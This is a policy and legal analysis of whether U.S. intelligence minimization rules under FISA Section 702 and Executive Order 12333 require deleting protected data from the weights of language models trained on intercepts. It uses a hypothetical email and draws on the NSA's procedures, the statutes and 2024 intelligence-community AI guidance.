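# Surveillance minimization rules and the weights of trained models

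## What minimization rules are and what training does to data

Minimization rules limit what an intelligence agency may acquire, keep, use and share about people it may not target. In the United States they protect "U.S. persons," meaning citizens, permanent residents, and certain U.S. companies and associations. These duties are easy to understand for files. An analyst can search a stored email, hide a name in it or delete it, and an inspector can later check whether the file is gone. But an agency can also use the email to train an AI model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and deleting the email does not change them. Weight-level minimization would mean applying these duties to the weights as well as the stored files.

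### Incidental collection and the two main authorities

Surveillance of one person also collects messages from the people who communicate with them. When a target abroad receives an email from an American in Ohio, the agency collecting the target's mail gets the American's words too. Officials call this incidental collection because the American was not the target, but it can be foreseeable and common.

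The scale of incidental collection is uncertain. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the U.S. intelligence agencies, put the number of foreign targets under the best-known program at 349,823 in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). There is no comparable figure for the Americans whose communications with those targets were collected. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists a lack of data on incidental collection among the complaints that reached Congress before it last overhauled the law. So if an agency trained a model on this material, outsiders would have no good way to estimate how much of the training text came from or concerned U.S. persons.

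That program takes its name from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress passed FISA in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that the executive branch had spied on people in the United States for their political views. The original act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and required the government to show it probable cause to believe that each target was a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed that requirement for foreigners abroad. Instead, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets, search the results and minimize information about Americans. The court either orders corrections or approves the certification for up to a year. After approval, the government can direct phone, email and cloud companies in the United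 States to hand over a target's communications.

No judge reviews the individual target, and the American who writes to the target never comes before the court. Most of her protection therefore depends on what the agency does with her email after collecting it. Because there is no earlier warrant to protect her, it matters whether the agency's duties after collection work on a trained model.

The other main authority is Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. It governs much of the intelligence collection that falls outside FISA, chiefly collection abroad. Under the order, an agency may collect, keep and share information about U.S. persons only under guidelines that its head issues and the Attorney General approves. No court reviews the guidelines, and they do not have to be renewed each year. An email that an agency collects from a foreign cable can therefore fall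 under different rules from an identical email that a U.S. provider hands over.

### Where Section 702 stands

Section 702 has lapsed, though collection under it has not stopped. It had been due to expire on 20 April 2026. The House voted 235 to 191 that month to extend the program for three years, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported, but the Senate did not, and Congress passed short extensions instead. Talks broke down in June after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting Director of National Intelligence. On 12 June an automatic repeal clause ended all of FISA's Title VII, which contained Section 702.

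Collection continues because of the transition rules. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that any order, authorization or directive already in force lasts until its own expiry date, and the court had approved a new certification three months before the repeal. That approval is classified, but a senators' letter, published by Sen. Wyden's office in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, dates the court's opinion and order to 17 March 2026. *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the approval runs until March 2027, and the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates the last day as 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply in the meantime. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told NPR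 that the law was clear on this (*A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, Michigan Public, 2026); a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

The minimization duties also continue, because Title VII still applies to orders that remain in effect after its expiration, and the court still oversees them. If Congress does not act before the certification runs out, the government will generally have to seek an order for each target under the older part of FISA. Those applications must also include minimization procedures, so the duties do not depend on Section 702.

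Supporters of the program want to restore it before the new Congress sits. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill, as Baratta reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants the matter settled by then because he expects "a very different 702" from the next Congress. Opponents include Senator Ron Wyden, who said he had never felt so close to real reform, as Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). On 18 November negotiators had not decided whether the defense bill would include the program, and an account from 4 December still described the law as lapsed. The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected messages for Americans. The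 debate has not visibly included what agencies may train on those messages.

### One email in the files

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper in Ohio emails a freight agent in Karachi about a late invoice. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs most U.S. signals intelligence, has targeted the agent's email address under Section 702 because it believes he ships parts for a weapons program.

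**Acquisition.** The provider hands over messages to and from the agent's address, including the bookkeeper's message. Minimization begins at this stage. Since 2024 the law has barred agencies from using Section 702 to collect messages that merely mention a target, so an email in which the bookkeeper gives a colleague the agent's address should not be collected.

**Storage.** The email enters a database as raw, or unminimized, data, which means nobody has yet reviewed it and cut it down under the rules. The government's explainer, *Minimizing United States Person Information Under FISA Section 702*, describes repositories open only to staff who have trained on the procedures and need the material for their work.

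**Query.** An analyst enters a search term. A search for the agent's address brings up the bookkeeper's email, even though nobody was looking for her. The law treats a search for her own name differently. With limited exceptions, FBI staff need approval from a supervisor or a lawyer before searching with a U.S. person's details, and they generally may not run such a search solely to investigate a crime. The FBI counted 119,383 of these searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025.

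**Masking.** Suppose the analyst now writes a report on the agent's shipments. Agencies may share information about a U.S. person only for limited reasons, most often because it is foreign intelligence or because the reader needs it to understand the intelligence. Neither reason applies to the bookkeeper's name, so the analyst writes "a U.S. person" in its place. An official who later wants the name has to ask for it and give a reason.

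With limited exceptions, agencies may keep unreviewed Section 702 data, such as an email no analyst has opened, for five years. The system then deletes it regardless of its content, a process called **age-off**.

**Purge.** Suppose the NSA discovers that the freight agent spent the week of the invoice in Houston. Section 702 covers only people outside the United States, so the agency should not have collected his mail that week. It must generally find and destroy those messages, though its procedures contain exemptions.

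These rules all assume that staff can locate the email. Its record has a date, from which the age-off period is counted, and a link to the address whose targeting led to its collection, so that someone can find the email again if the targeting was wrong. The name is at a known place in the text, where an analyst can replace it.

### The same email in training

Suppose the agency puts the email into a language model's training data before any of those deletions. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number from a fixed list. The model is a formula with billions of weights. Given the tokens so far, it calculates the probability that each token on the list comes next.

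Training compares those probabilities with the text. Say the email reads "the invoice is late", and after "the invoice is" the model gives "late" a probability of 0.02. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For a whole text it is the sum over all positions:

L(w) = − Σ log p(token *t* | earlier tokens; w)

Here w stands for all the weights together. For the single token "late" the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.91. The training program then works backwards through the formula and finds, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. This set of slopes is the gradient, g. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

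w(new) = w(old) − η · g(w(old))

The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After the step, the model might give "late" a probability of 0.021, for a loss of about 3.86. The same step covers every other token in the email, including the bookkeeper's name and the invoice number. In practice, the program also averages over a batch of many texts, so each update to the weights combines the email's effect with those of the other texts in the batch.

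Training on an email slightly changes many of the model's weights, and these changes together make the email's sequence of words a little more probable. The program never copies the email itself into the model. Deleting the email from every disk the agency owns therefore does not change the weights.

It might seem that the agency could keep a record of the email's push and later reverse it. That works only if training stopped right there. Let E be the email and F the next text, and let w₀ be the weights before either, with w₁ the weights after E. Training on both gives

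w₂ = w₀ − η · g_E(w₀) − η · g_F(w₁)

whereas training on F alone would have given w₀ − η · g_F(w₀). Adding the email's push back to w₂ removes the middle term, but it leaves an error of η · [g_F(w₀) − g_F(w₁)]. The program worked out the push from F on weights that the email had already moved, so some of the email's influence now lies inside the update from F. After one further step the error is tiny. A real run continues for many thousands of steps, each calculated from the result of the last, and a simple subtraction no longer gives the model that would have existed without the email.

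The shifts in the weights may only make the model slightly better at predicting how people write about invoices. They may also be specific enough for someone to recover the bookkeeper's name and the invoice number, which researchers call extraction. The shifts alone therefore don't prove that the model "has" the email in a legally significant sense. The encoding of particular examples in weights is called memorization, and how much of it occurs has to be measured by experiment.

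### Four ways to give a model the email

How much of the email ends up in the weights depends on how the agency uses it. Training from scratch starts with random weights and builds the whole model from the training data. For a large language model, that data can be ten trillion tokens or more. A 200-token email would be one part in fifty billion of a ten-trillion-token dataset.

An agency with a stock of intercepts would more plausibly fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on new data. The steps are the same, but the bookkeeper's email makes up a larger share of the data. In a fine-tuning set of 50 million tokens it is one part in 250,000, and developers often train on such a set several times. Fine-tuning also spreads its changes over weights that already hold the results of earlier training, so the new material is not stored in a separate place from which it could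 be removed.

An adapter gives the agency a separate set of weights that it can delete. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones beside them. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 16.8 million numbers, stays unchanged. The developer trains two thin blocks, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product the model adds to the original. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. But if the agency trained the adapter on a million emails, the bookkeeper's email is mixed with the others, just as it would be in an ordinary fine-tuned model. To remove hers, the agency would have to give up what the adapter learned from all of them.

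Retrieval lets a model use the emails without being trained on them, so its weights do not change. The emails stay in an outside store. When an analyst asks a question, a search program finds the relevant emails and adds their text to the model's input for that answer. If the agency deletes an email and any entry for it in the search index, the next answer cannot draw on it. Copies may survive in logs and in answers that analysts have saved, but these are files that the ordinary rules can cover. Whether an agency's use of AI on intercepted data raises a familiar minimization problem or a new one therefore depends on whether the data ever changed any weights.

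### What the public knows about such training

Agencies have trained models on intercepted data before. NSA slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015 describe SKYNET, a program that applied machine learning to mobile-phone records from Pakistan to try to identify al-Qaeda couriers by their travel and calling patterns. SKYNET used a classifier, a model that sorts people or things into categories, and worked on call records rather than the words of messages, so it provides little evidence about language models.

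Public evidence on language models is thin. In 2024 Microsoft gave U.S. intelligence agencies a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that was cut off from the internet, and said it could read files without learning from them, which resembles retrieval. The U.S. government also issued guidance that year on how intelligence agencies should treat AI models, so officials have at least thought about models that contain protected data. The public does not know whether any U.S. agency has trained or fine-tuned a language model on raw intercepts under either authority, or what such an agency would have done with the model when the underlying files reached their deletion date.

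Secret court rulings add to the difficulty. ODNI released redacted versions of the court's March 2025 opinion and that year's minimization procedures (ODNI, 2025), so outsiders can read most of the rules. The March 2026 opinion, on which all current collection rests, was still secret in November, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued to obtain it. EPIC's announcement refers to "major compliance problems" in the program. Until the opinion is released, outsiders cannot check whether the court considered model training.

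The written duties are therefore the most solid place to start, and the invented email can test them. Suppose the NSA learns about the agent's week in Houston a year after it fine-tuned a model on his correspondence. Staff can look up the bookkeeper's email, destroy it and record that they did so. The model has no entry to look up, no date from which to count five years and no known location where a name could be masked. Which of the duties still apply to the weights, and can an agency carry them out there?

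## What the NSA's procedures require to be destroyed, and what they exempt

The NSA's duties to destroy Section 702 data come mainly from an 18-page document, *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency*. The July 2024 version, which ODNI released in redacted form in May 2025, does not mention trained models, so any duty to change a model's weights, or permission to leave them alone, has to come from general words such as "information," "retain" and "process."

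The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved a revised version of the procedures on 18 March 2025. In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge called the agencies' procedures "very similar" to the earlier set and reviewed the few revisions. The NSA's revisions concerned lawyers' messages to clients and the vetting of foreign travelers, and they left the general destruction rules and the exemptions unchanged. The judge also approved applying the new rules to data the NSA had collected under earlier certifications, in place of the rules that applied at the time.

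The government has still not disclosed whether the clauses changed again in March 2026. On 24 September, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the legal deadline for declassifying the FISA Court's March opinion had passed almost two weeks earlier.

### What the NSA must destroy

Most of the NSA's duties to destroy data begin when staff recognize what a message is. The agency must destroy raw data "upon recognition" if it contains information about a U.S. person and does not meet the retention standards. Those standards let the agency keep a message containing such information if, for example, its rules would allow it to share the message with the U.S. person's identity included, or if the message is evidence of a crime and goes to law enforcement.

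An agency can train a model without anyone learning that the bookkeeper is American, and the procedures do not require staff to review raw messages before running software on them. The agency could therefore train on much material that it would have to destroy if an analyst opened it.

Sorting the data by machine makes that position harder to defend. Suppose a classifier marks 30,000 of a million messages as probably domestic. The NSA could argue that recognition requires human judgment, because the general destruction rule requires "personnel" to exercise "reasonable judgment." But the procedures also refer to machine actions that "identify" information. And if the NSA acts on the classifier's labels for other purposes, it can hardly claim not to know them when deciding what to destroy.

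Unopened messages fall under the age limit, which runs for five years from the expiry of the certification that authorized the collection, not from the date of the message. The certifications that the court approved on 4 April 2024 were due to expire on 4 April 2025, so the NSA could keep an unopened message from the first week of that period until 4 April 2030, almost six years. Everything the agency collected under one certification reaches its limit on the same day. For a model trained on the messages, this is easier to plan for than a separate date for each one, since staff know years ahead when a whole batch of training data must be destroyed. For collection under the current approval, that day could be in March 2032 if the 2026 procedures keep the rule.

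To hold raw data longer, the NSA must determine that "each specific item" meets the retention standards, so keeping a million training messages would require a million decisions. For foreign communications that involve U.S. persons, the head of the NSA's Operations Directorate can also extend the period in writing for "a specific category of communications" if intelligence requirements call for it, and the court must be told of each extension. An NSA lawyer might argue that a training set is such a category, though "messages we trained on" describes what the agency did with the communications more than it describes the communications themselves.

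Domestic communications get stricter treatment. These are messages whose sender and recipients all appear to have been in the United States when the NSA collected them. The agency must destroy such a message promptly unless its Director decides in writing, message by message, that the NSA had properly targeted one of the parties and that the message qualifies for an exemption. To qualify, it must contain significant foreign intelligence, evidence of a crime, information about an imminent threat to life or property, or something the government needs to assess a weakness in its communications security. Value as training data does not qualify a message for exemption. The same rule covers messages from a foreign target who turns out to have been in the United States, so it applies to those from the freight agent's week in Houston.

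Several narrower rules are simple to apply before training, when an engineer can filter the training set, but difficult afterwards, because a message cannot be segregated within finished weights. If the checks on targets' locations malfunction, the NSA may not use what it collected in that period unless it concludes that the target was abroad. Messages that merely mention a target are "unauthorized acquisitions," and the agency must destroy them when it recognizes them. Staff must segregate privileged messages between lawyers and clients about a U.S. criminal charge.

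The storage rules are easy to apply to model weights. If weights hold raw traffic, the NSA can label the whole model file and restrict it to trained staff, as it does with its repositories. This would limit who might extract a message from the weights, but the message would still be stored in them.

### The timetable for a wrongly targeted account

The most detailed rules apply when the NSA should not have targeted an account. The Justice Department's National Security Division reviews the basis for each targeting decision. If it thinks the basis may have been insufficient, it notifies the NSA and ODNI in writing, and the time limit starts with that notice.

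Within 10 business days, the NSA must begin identifying everything it acquired from the account, along with its reporting of that information, and adding the identifiers to the Master Purge List. Listing an item limits its further use and sharing while officials decide what to do with it. The NSA must finish this work within 90 calendar days of the notice. Meanwhile, the Division and ODNI decide whether the targeting was proper, and the Division must report to the court on any case still undecided after 60 days.

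If they find the targeting proper, the identifiers can come off the list. If they find it improper and the listing is complete, the NSA has 30 calendar days to finish destroying the data. It must also revise or recall reports that contain the information and tell the recipients to stop using it.

If the final finding arrives within the first 90 days, destruction should be complete by about day 120. The procedures set no deadline for the finding, so the process can take longer. An agency that misses one of its own deadlines must promptly explain why to the Division and ODNI, and the Division then notifies the court. If the NSA could not remove an account's messages from a model within 30 days, it would have to give that explanation. The report would at least inform a judge of the problem, though it would not excuse the failure. Agencies have also failed to purge ordinary files, so a report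 of a missed deadline would not be unusual in itself.

### A model trained on one million messages

Suppose the NSA fine-tunes a language model on one million Section 702 messages and gives the model to analysts. Then one message reaches its age limit. The NSA learns that the freight agent spent a week in Houston, and staff recognize the bookkeeper's email as domestic. The Justice Department and ODNI find that the NSA wrongly targeted another account, which supplied 400 of the messages, or 0.04 percent of the training set.

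| Event | What the NSA must do with the files | Deadline | Ways to keep a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message ages off | Delete it | Five years after its certification expired | A finding that this item meets the retention standards, or a written extension for its category |
| The bookkeeper's email proves domestic | Destroy it | Promptly, once staff recognize it | The Director's written decision on this message, under one of the four conditions |
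| An account with 400 messages proves wrongly targeted | List all 400, limit their use, destroy them and recall reports | 10 business days to begin listing, 90 days to finish, 30 days to destroy after the final finding | Only a litigation hold |

A litigation hold requires the NSA to preserve data for a lawsuit, and it can delay the other two deletions as well. People who are not working on the case ordinarily lose access to the data. The bookkeeper's email concerns only a late invoice, so none of the Director's conditions applies.

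These steps are routine for the files, but how they apply to the weights depends on whether the NSA still "retains" the information after deleting the files. The procedures define neither "retain" nor "destroy."

On a narrow reading, the duties apply only to individual items. The text refers to "each specific item," to identifiers on a list and to communications that staff can recognize, and weights are none of these. The National Counterterrorism Center's procedures, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court quoted in 2025, define raw information as data in substantially the format in which the NSA or FBI acquired it, or data processed only enough for someone to evaluate it. Weights do not fit that definition either. On this reading, the NSA would have no further duty in any of the three cases and could keep using the model unchanged.

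The rule on recalling reports supports a broader reading. Analysts rarely copy an intercept into a report. They put what matters into their own words, yet the NSA must still revise or recall a report "containing that information." So information can remain subject to the rules after its form changes, and it is hard to see why a model's weights should differ from a paraphrase if someone can recover the message from them.

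On this reading, the NSA must remove the bookkeeper's email from the model promptly and the aged-off message by a date it knew in advance. For the 400 messages, it must limit the use of everything from the account within 90 days of the notice, possibly before anyone has made a final finding. Software can block a listed file by its identifier, but the 400 messages have no identifiers inside the model. Unless engineers had some other way to stop the model from drawing on them, the agency would have to take the model out of service, and might also have to recall copies given to the CIA or FBI. Reports that analysts wrote with the model's help are even harder to deal with, because the model's answers don't show which training messages influenced them.

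The broad reading is convincing when someone can recover a message from the model, but weak when the model has only become slightly better at predicting business English. If an analyst writes better reports after years of reading intercepts, nobody would claim that every report "contains" them. Determining which description fits a given model and message depends partly on measurement.

### The exemption for building and testing systems

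Even if weights hold information that the NSA must destroy, an exemption might let the agency keep it. Under Section 2, "nothing in these procedures" restricts "activities necessary to create, test, or conduct technical maintenance" of systems that process or store Section 702 data.

An NSA lawyer could make a good case from this clause. A model that translates or sorts intercepts is a system that processes Section 702 data, and engineers create it by training it. The exemption applies to the whole document, including the age limit and the purge rules. It also has no end date, whereas the exemption for checking whether someone has broken into NSA systems allows only one year of retention.

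Still, the clause covers only necessary activities. An analyst who puts questions to the finished model a year after training ends is not creating, testing or maintaining it, so the clause does not cover that use. The agency would also have to explain why its engineers needed these messages rather than public text or intercepts that had already passed review. Staff who rely on the exemption must still follow the rest of the procedures "to the maximum extent practicable." If they can practicably leave out messages close to their age limit, or retrain without the 400, the exemption does not excuse them from doing so.

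The clause on building and maintaining systems has no end date, but this gives the government only limited support for keeping data indefinitely. When the drafters wanted to allow indefinite retention, they said so explicitly. The NSA may keep certain records of its own staff's computer activity indefinitely, but solely to protect its networks from unauthorized access and use. It would be odd if the systems clause gave a wider permission just by omitting an end date.

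The exemption probably covers the training run and the engineers' working copies, but not years of ordinary use of a model that still contains purged messages. The government would have a stronger argument if the model needed frequent retraining to keep working, because the exemption also lists maintenance.

### Whether a model only "processes" data

Much of this depends on the NSA's definition of "process," which covers the steps needed to make raw data intelligible, and also machine actions that identify, curate, label or organize it. The definition excludes showing information to a person for inspection. It also excludes cases where a machine produces information without human inspection and makes "affirmative use" of it for investigation, analysis or prevention.

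The definition helps determine which systems the exemption covers, but it is not a separate permission to keep data. A model that detects the language of a recording or tags messages by topic is processing them. A chatbot that answers an analyst's question about the freight agent is showing information to a person. A model that scans messages overnight and adds names to a watchlist is making affirmative use of information that nobody has inspected.

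The government could reply that a chatbot that labels messages is processing them, even if it also does other things. It could also argue that the exemption covers systems that "store" Section 702 data. But by relying on "store", the government would concede that the weights contain the data, and the narrow reading of the destruction rules holds only if they do not.

The court has also considered whether using certain search tools counts as a "query." In April 2024 it held that using a new CIA capability for reviewing large volumes of information did not, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*; the details are secret. The FBI had a filter that let staff select people in contact with foreign targets and review their communications, but switched it off after the Justice Department found that each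 selection ran a new query on raw data. The court's March 2026 ruling also addressed filters, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The New York Times reported that the judge told agencies to re-engineer them, because narrowing the results to an American's messages turns a search for a foreign target into a search for a U.S. person. Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed that detail.

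These decisions concerned the rules on queries, and no public source connects them to model training. But they suggest that officials and the court consider what a tool lets its user find out. If they took the same approach to a model that draws on intercepts to answer questions about an American, the NSA would struggle to classify it as mere processing.

### Encrypted data and technical information

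The age limit has an exception for data that appears to be encrypted or to contain a secret meaning. The NSA may keep this data for as long as codebreakers are working on it or it is "of use in" their work. Once someone deciphers it, a new five-year period begins. The exception helps an agency that wants to train a codebreaking model on encrypted traffic.

The exception for encrypted messages does not extend to ordinary messages in a model's weights merely because nobody can read them there. The bookkeeper's email arrived in plain English, and the agency itself turned it into numbers. If the agency's own conversion counted as encryption, the agency could avoid every age limit by encrypting its disks.

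The rule on technical information gives the government a better argument for keeping a model's weights. The NSA may keep technical information "contained in, or derived from" foreign communications, with no fixed time limit, for as long as it uses that information for codebreaking or for making data intelligible. The rule's examples are encryption algorithms, keys and credentials. Weights are technical, they derive from the messages, and a translation model makes foreign messages intelligible. Elsewhere the procedures let the NSA send raw material to foreign governments for translation as a form of "further processing and analysis," which supports treating translation as a way of making data intelligible.

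But a key or a password reveals almost nothing about what people wrote to each other, and courts often interpret a general term in light of the examples beside it. Weights that can reproduce the bookkeeper's invoice are not much like a key. The clause also applies only to its own section, on keeping foreign communications that involve U.S. persons, so it does not lift the separate duties to destroy domestic messages and data from improper targeting. In the million-message case, it could at most exempt a translation model from having to remove the aged-off message, and even that is doubtful because the five-year limit on raw data is in a different section. It would not cover the bookkeeper's email or the 400 messages.

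The NSA would face few problems with age-off if analysts reviewed messages first and the agency trained a model only on those between non-U.S. persons. The procedures leave foreign communications of non-U.S. persons to other laws and policies, and staff may presume that someone is not a U.S. person if that person is abroad or their location is unknown. A purge could still affect the model, because the agency must destroy everything from an improperly targeted account, whoever wrote it.

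### What the statutes add

All of these procedures rest on the legal definition in 50 U.S.C. § 1801(h). They must be "reasonably designed" to minimize the acquisition and retention of nonpublic information about U.S. persons who have not consented, and to prohibit its dissemination, consistent with the government's need for foreign intelligence. An agency must therefore reduce retention but need not eliminate it. The court could approve rules that tolerate some traces of this information in a model's weights if the agency showed that it needed the model and had kept the traces small.

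The definition refers to information and does not mention files. In the same section, Congress defined the "contents" of a communication to include its existence. A test showing only that the bookkeeper's email was in the training data would reveal that the email existed.

Collection under Executive Order 12333 comes under a different limit, in the U.S. Code's *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications*, 50 U.S.C. § 1813. It applies where no court order or similar legal process authorizes the collection and the agency can reasonably expect to pick up messages to or from U.S. persons. The agency may not retain such a communication for more than five years, with seven exceptions. Four depend on the message itself:

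- staff have determined that it is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or is necessary to understand it
- a law enforcement agency holds it as likely evidence of a crime
- it is enciphered or seems to have a secret meaning
- all the parties appear to be non-U.S. persons.

The other exceptions cover an imminent threat to human life, "technical assurance or compliance purposes," and cases where the agency's head decides that national security requires longer retention.

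The section does not define technical assurance. An agency might argue that it must keep old training messages to test new versions of a model. But the term appears alongside compliance, court orders and discovery, which suggests checking a system more than operating one. The agency must also report access to the data to the congressional intelligence committees every year. An agency that wanted to keep a model could do so openly and more straightforwardly through the agency head's power to retain information. The agency head must certify to those committees why and for how long the agency will keep the information, exactly what it is, and how the agency will protect people's privacy.

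It may not need to, because Section 1813 limits how long an agency keeps a "communication," whereas Section 1801(h) covers "information." Weights that reproduce an email word for word might count as keeping the communication, but weights that hold only some of the facts in it probably do not. A model that the NSA trained on foreign cable intercepts could therefore be subject to a weaker limit than an identical model trained on Section 702 data.

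Running a model might also be a crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Criminal sanctions*, 50 U.S.C. § 1809(a)(2), an official commits an offense by intentionally disclosing or using information from electronic surveillance that the official knew, or had reason to know, was unauthorized by law. The Department of Justice's archived guide for prosecutors, *50 U.S.C. § 1809*, lists both intent and knowledge among the elements. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, according to *War and National Defense*, an online edition of the statute.

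Some purges involve no unauthorized surveillance. Section 702 barred the government from targeting anyone it knew to be in the United States. The NSA reasonably believed that the freight agent was abroad, so collecting his Houston mail may well have been lawful, even though the agency must destroy it. By contrast, the agency has reason to know that the 400 messages came from unauthorized surveillance once the Justice Department and ODNI have found that the targeting was improper from the start, and arguably as soon as it receives the first written notice.

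If engineers then fed the 400 messages into a new training run, they would be using the information in the ordinary sense, because the program calculates the new weights from the text. It is less clear whether analysts use the information when they run a model the NSA trained before the notice. The messages helped set the weights, and the weights produce every answer. FISA also treats using information as separate from keeping or sharing it. The original act, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-511* (1978), let officials use or disclose information about U.S. persons only in line with minimization procedures. But the crime requires an intentional use of information. An analyst who asks the model to translate a Korean shipping notice is not trying to use anything in the 400 messages, and courts tend to read criminal statutes narrowly when the wording is unclear.

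Whether running the model counts as using the messages probably depends on what the analyst asks and what the model returns. If she asks about the owner of the wrongly targeted account and the model's answer draws on his messages, she has used the information, and after the notice the agency could hardly claim it didn't know. Producing a translation with no recognizable trace of the messages probably doesn't count as use. But the NSA cannot reliably predict which prompts will make the model reproduce the messages. Until someone has checked whether it can, the agency can be sure of avoiding the risk only by not running the model.

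## U.S. guidance on intelligence agencies' AI models and the dispute over it

The NSA's procedures do not mention trained models, but 2024 guidance from government lawyers does. The guidance covers foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 that an agency can buy and adapt. An agency that fine-tunes one on protected data must follow the rules for that data, including those on retention. The guidance does not explain how to do so once the data has changed the model's weights.

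Tal Feldman argues in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026) that rules written for records make no sense for weights, and that officials should judge a model by what it reveals. Civil-liberties writers think AI is already weakening those rules, so they are wary of any exemption.

### What the guidance asks of agencies

AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, has the full text of the *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024). Lawyers from several agencies wrote the guidance and acknowledged that foundation models differ substantially from the technology that the drafters of Executive Order 12333 had in mind. The guidance supplements existing law and cannot override it, so the court-approved procedures for Section 702 data still take precedence.

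Under the guidance, acquiring a model does not "by itself, generally" amount to collecting its training data. Most commercial models were trained on text about millions of Americans, so if buying one counted as collecting that text, the agency would have privacy duties for a large part of the internet. The answer can change with the facts, particularly whether the agency can access the data in its original form, for example by reverse engineering the model, and whether it has the authority and intent to do so.

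The lawyers treat fine-tuning on the agency's own data more strictly. They call the data at issue "covered information," meaning anything that falls under the agency's Attorney General-approved guidelines, including information about U.S. persons. An agency must follow those guidelines whether it uses covered information to change a model's weights or only connects the model to a store of it. The lawyers added the step of coordinating with the Justice Department and ODNI for information obtained or derived from FISA surveillance, which would include the Ohio bookkeeper's email.

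The verbs vary in force, and part of the later dispute depends on them.

| What the agency does | Verb | What the text provides |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a model | should | Review its purpose, its uses and, where practicable, its training data |
| Fine-tunes a model or connects it to outside data | may | Permission to do so |
| Uses covered information for either | must | Comply with its guidelines, "including where applicable" the rules on use, querying, retention and dissemination |
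| Uses covered information for either | cannot | Proceed without an authorized purpose and a finding that the use complies |
| Prepares for either | should | Take all necessary steps beforehand, such as consulting its lawyers |
| Uses FISA data for either | should not | Proceed without coordinating with the Justice Department and ODNI |
| Prompts any model | must | Have an authorized purpose |
| Prompts a model trained on data that has query rules | may | Those rules "may also apply" to the prompt |
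| Gets U.S. person information in an answer | should | Explore ways to mark it so that others can trace it to the model |

The lawyers use "may" when discussing query rules, but they are firmer in their example, where an agency has trained a model on Executive Order 12333 data and the query rules for that data "would apply."

The provisions on answers lead to an odd result for purged data, a case the lawyers did not address. When a prompt returns information that the agency already holds, the answer does not normally count as new collection. If the agency does not currently hold the information, and someone copies, saves or uses it, the agency should presume that it has collected it. Suppose the NSA destroys the bookkeeper's email because the freight agent was in Houston that week, and a year later the fine-tuned model reproduces it for an analyst. Read literally, the guidance would treat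 the email as newly collected, perhaps with a new retention period. The alternative is that the NSA held the email in the weights all along, in which case it never finished the purge.

The guidance also does not authorize an agency to give others access to a model that it has trained on collected information; any such proposal needs "separate consideration." Congress and the White House have since encouraged more sharing. A law of December 2025, printed in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, requires officials to identify, within a year, AI systems that several agencies could reuse. Each agency's chief AI officer must then adopt a policy to promote sharing the systems' components, including "models and model weights." In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President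 Trump ordered officials to start joint exchanges of data and models within 120 days. Neither text suspends the privacy rules. If the NSA shares a model and later has to purge some of the model's training data, it may have to recall every copy.

### Whether the guidance still applies

The lawyers agreed to review their guidance every six months after the Biden administration issued NSM-25, its national-security memorandum on AI, on 24 October 2024. Three reviews should therefore have taken place by the end of April 2026. Feldman reports that the government has published no revision. Officials may have done the reviews without announcing them, since the text does not commit them to publishing the results.

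In June 2026, NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance." That phrase clearly covers the framework that accompanied NSM-25, which had prohibited certain uses of AI and set out concrete steps to protect people's rights, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. It is less clear whether the phrase covers the Interim Guidance, which NSPM-11 does not name. The lawyers had tied their review schedule to NSM-25 and repeatedly told agencies to follow its framework, which suggests that the guidance was rescinded too. But the guidance concerns how the Attorney General's guidelines apply to models, and those guidelines rest on Executive Order 12333, which NSPM-11 did not change.

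Rescission would leave in place the Attorney General's guidelines, the NSA's court-approved procedures and the five-year limit in 50 U.S.C. § 1813. Agencies would lose the government's clearest public statement that fine-tuning triggers these rules, along with the advice to coordinate with the Justice Department before training on FISA data.

The new memorandum forbids the use of AI for unlawful surveillance and requires respect for privacy law, but it does not address retention or deletion in models. It orders a governance policy for AI in national-security systems and a classified annex, both due within 90 days, by late September. The policy does not appear to have been published, and the memorandum does not require it to be.

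### Feldman's argument that learning is not storing

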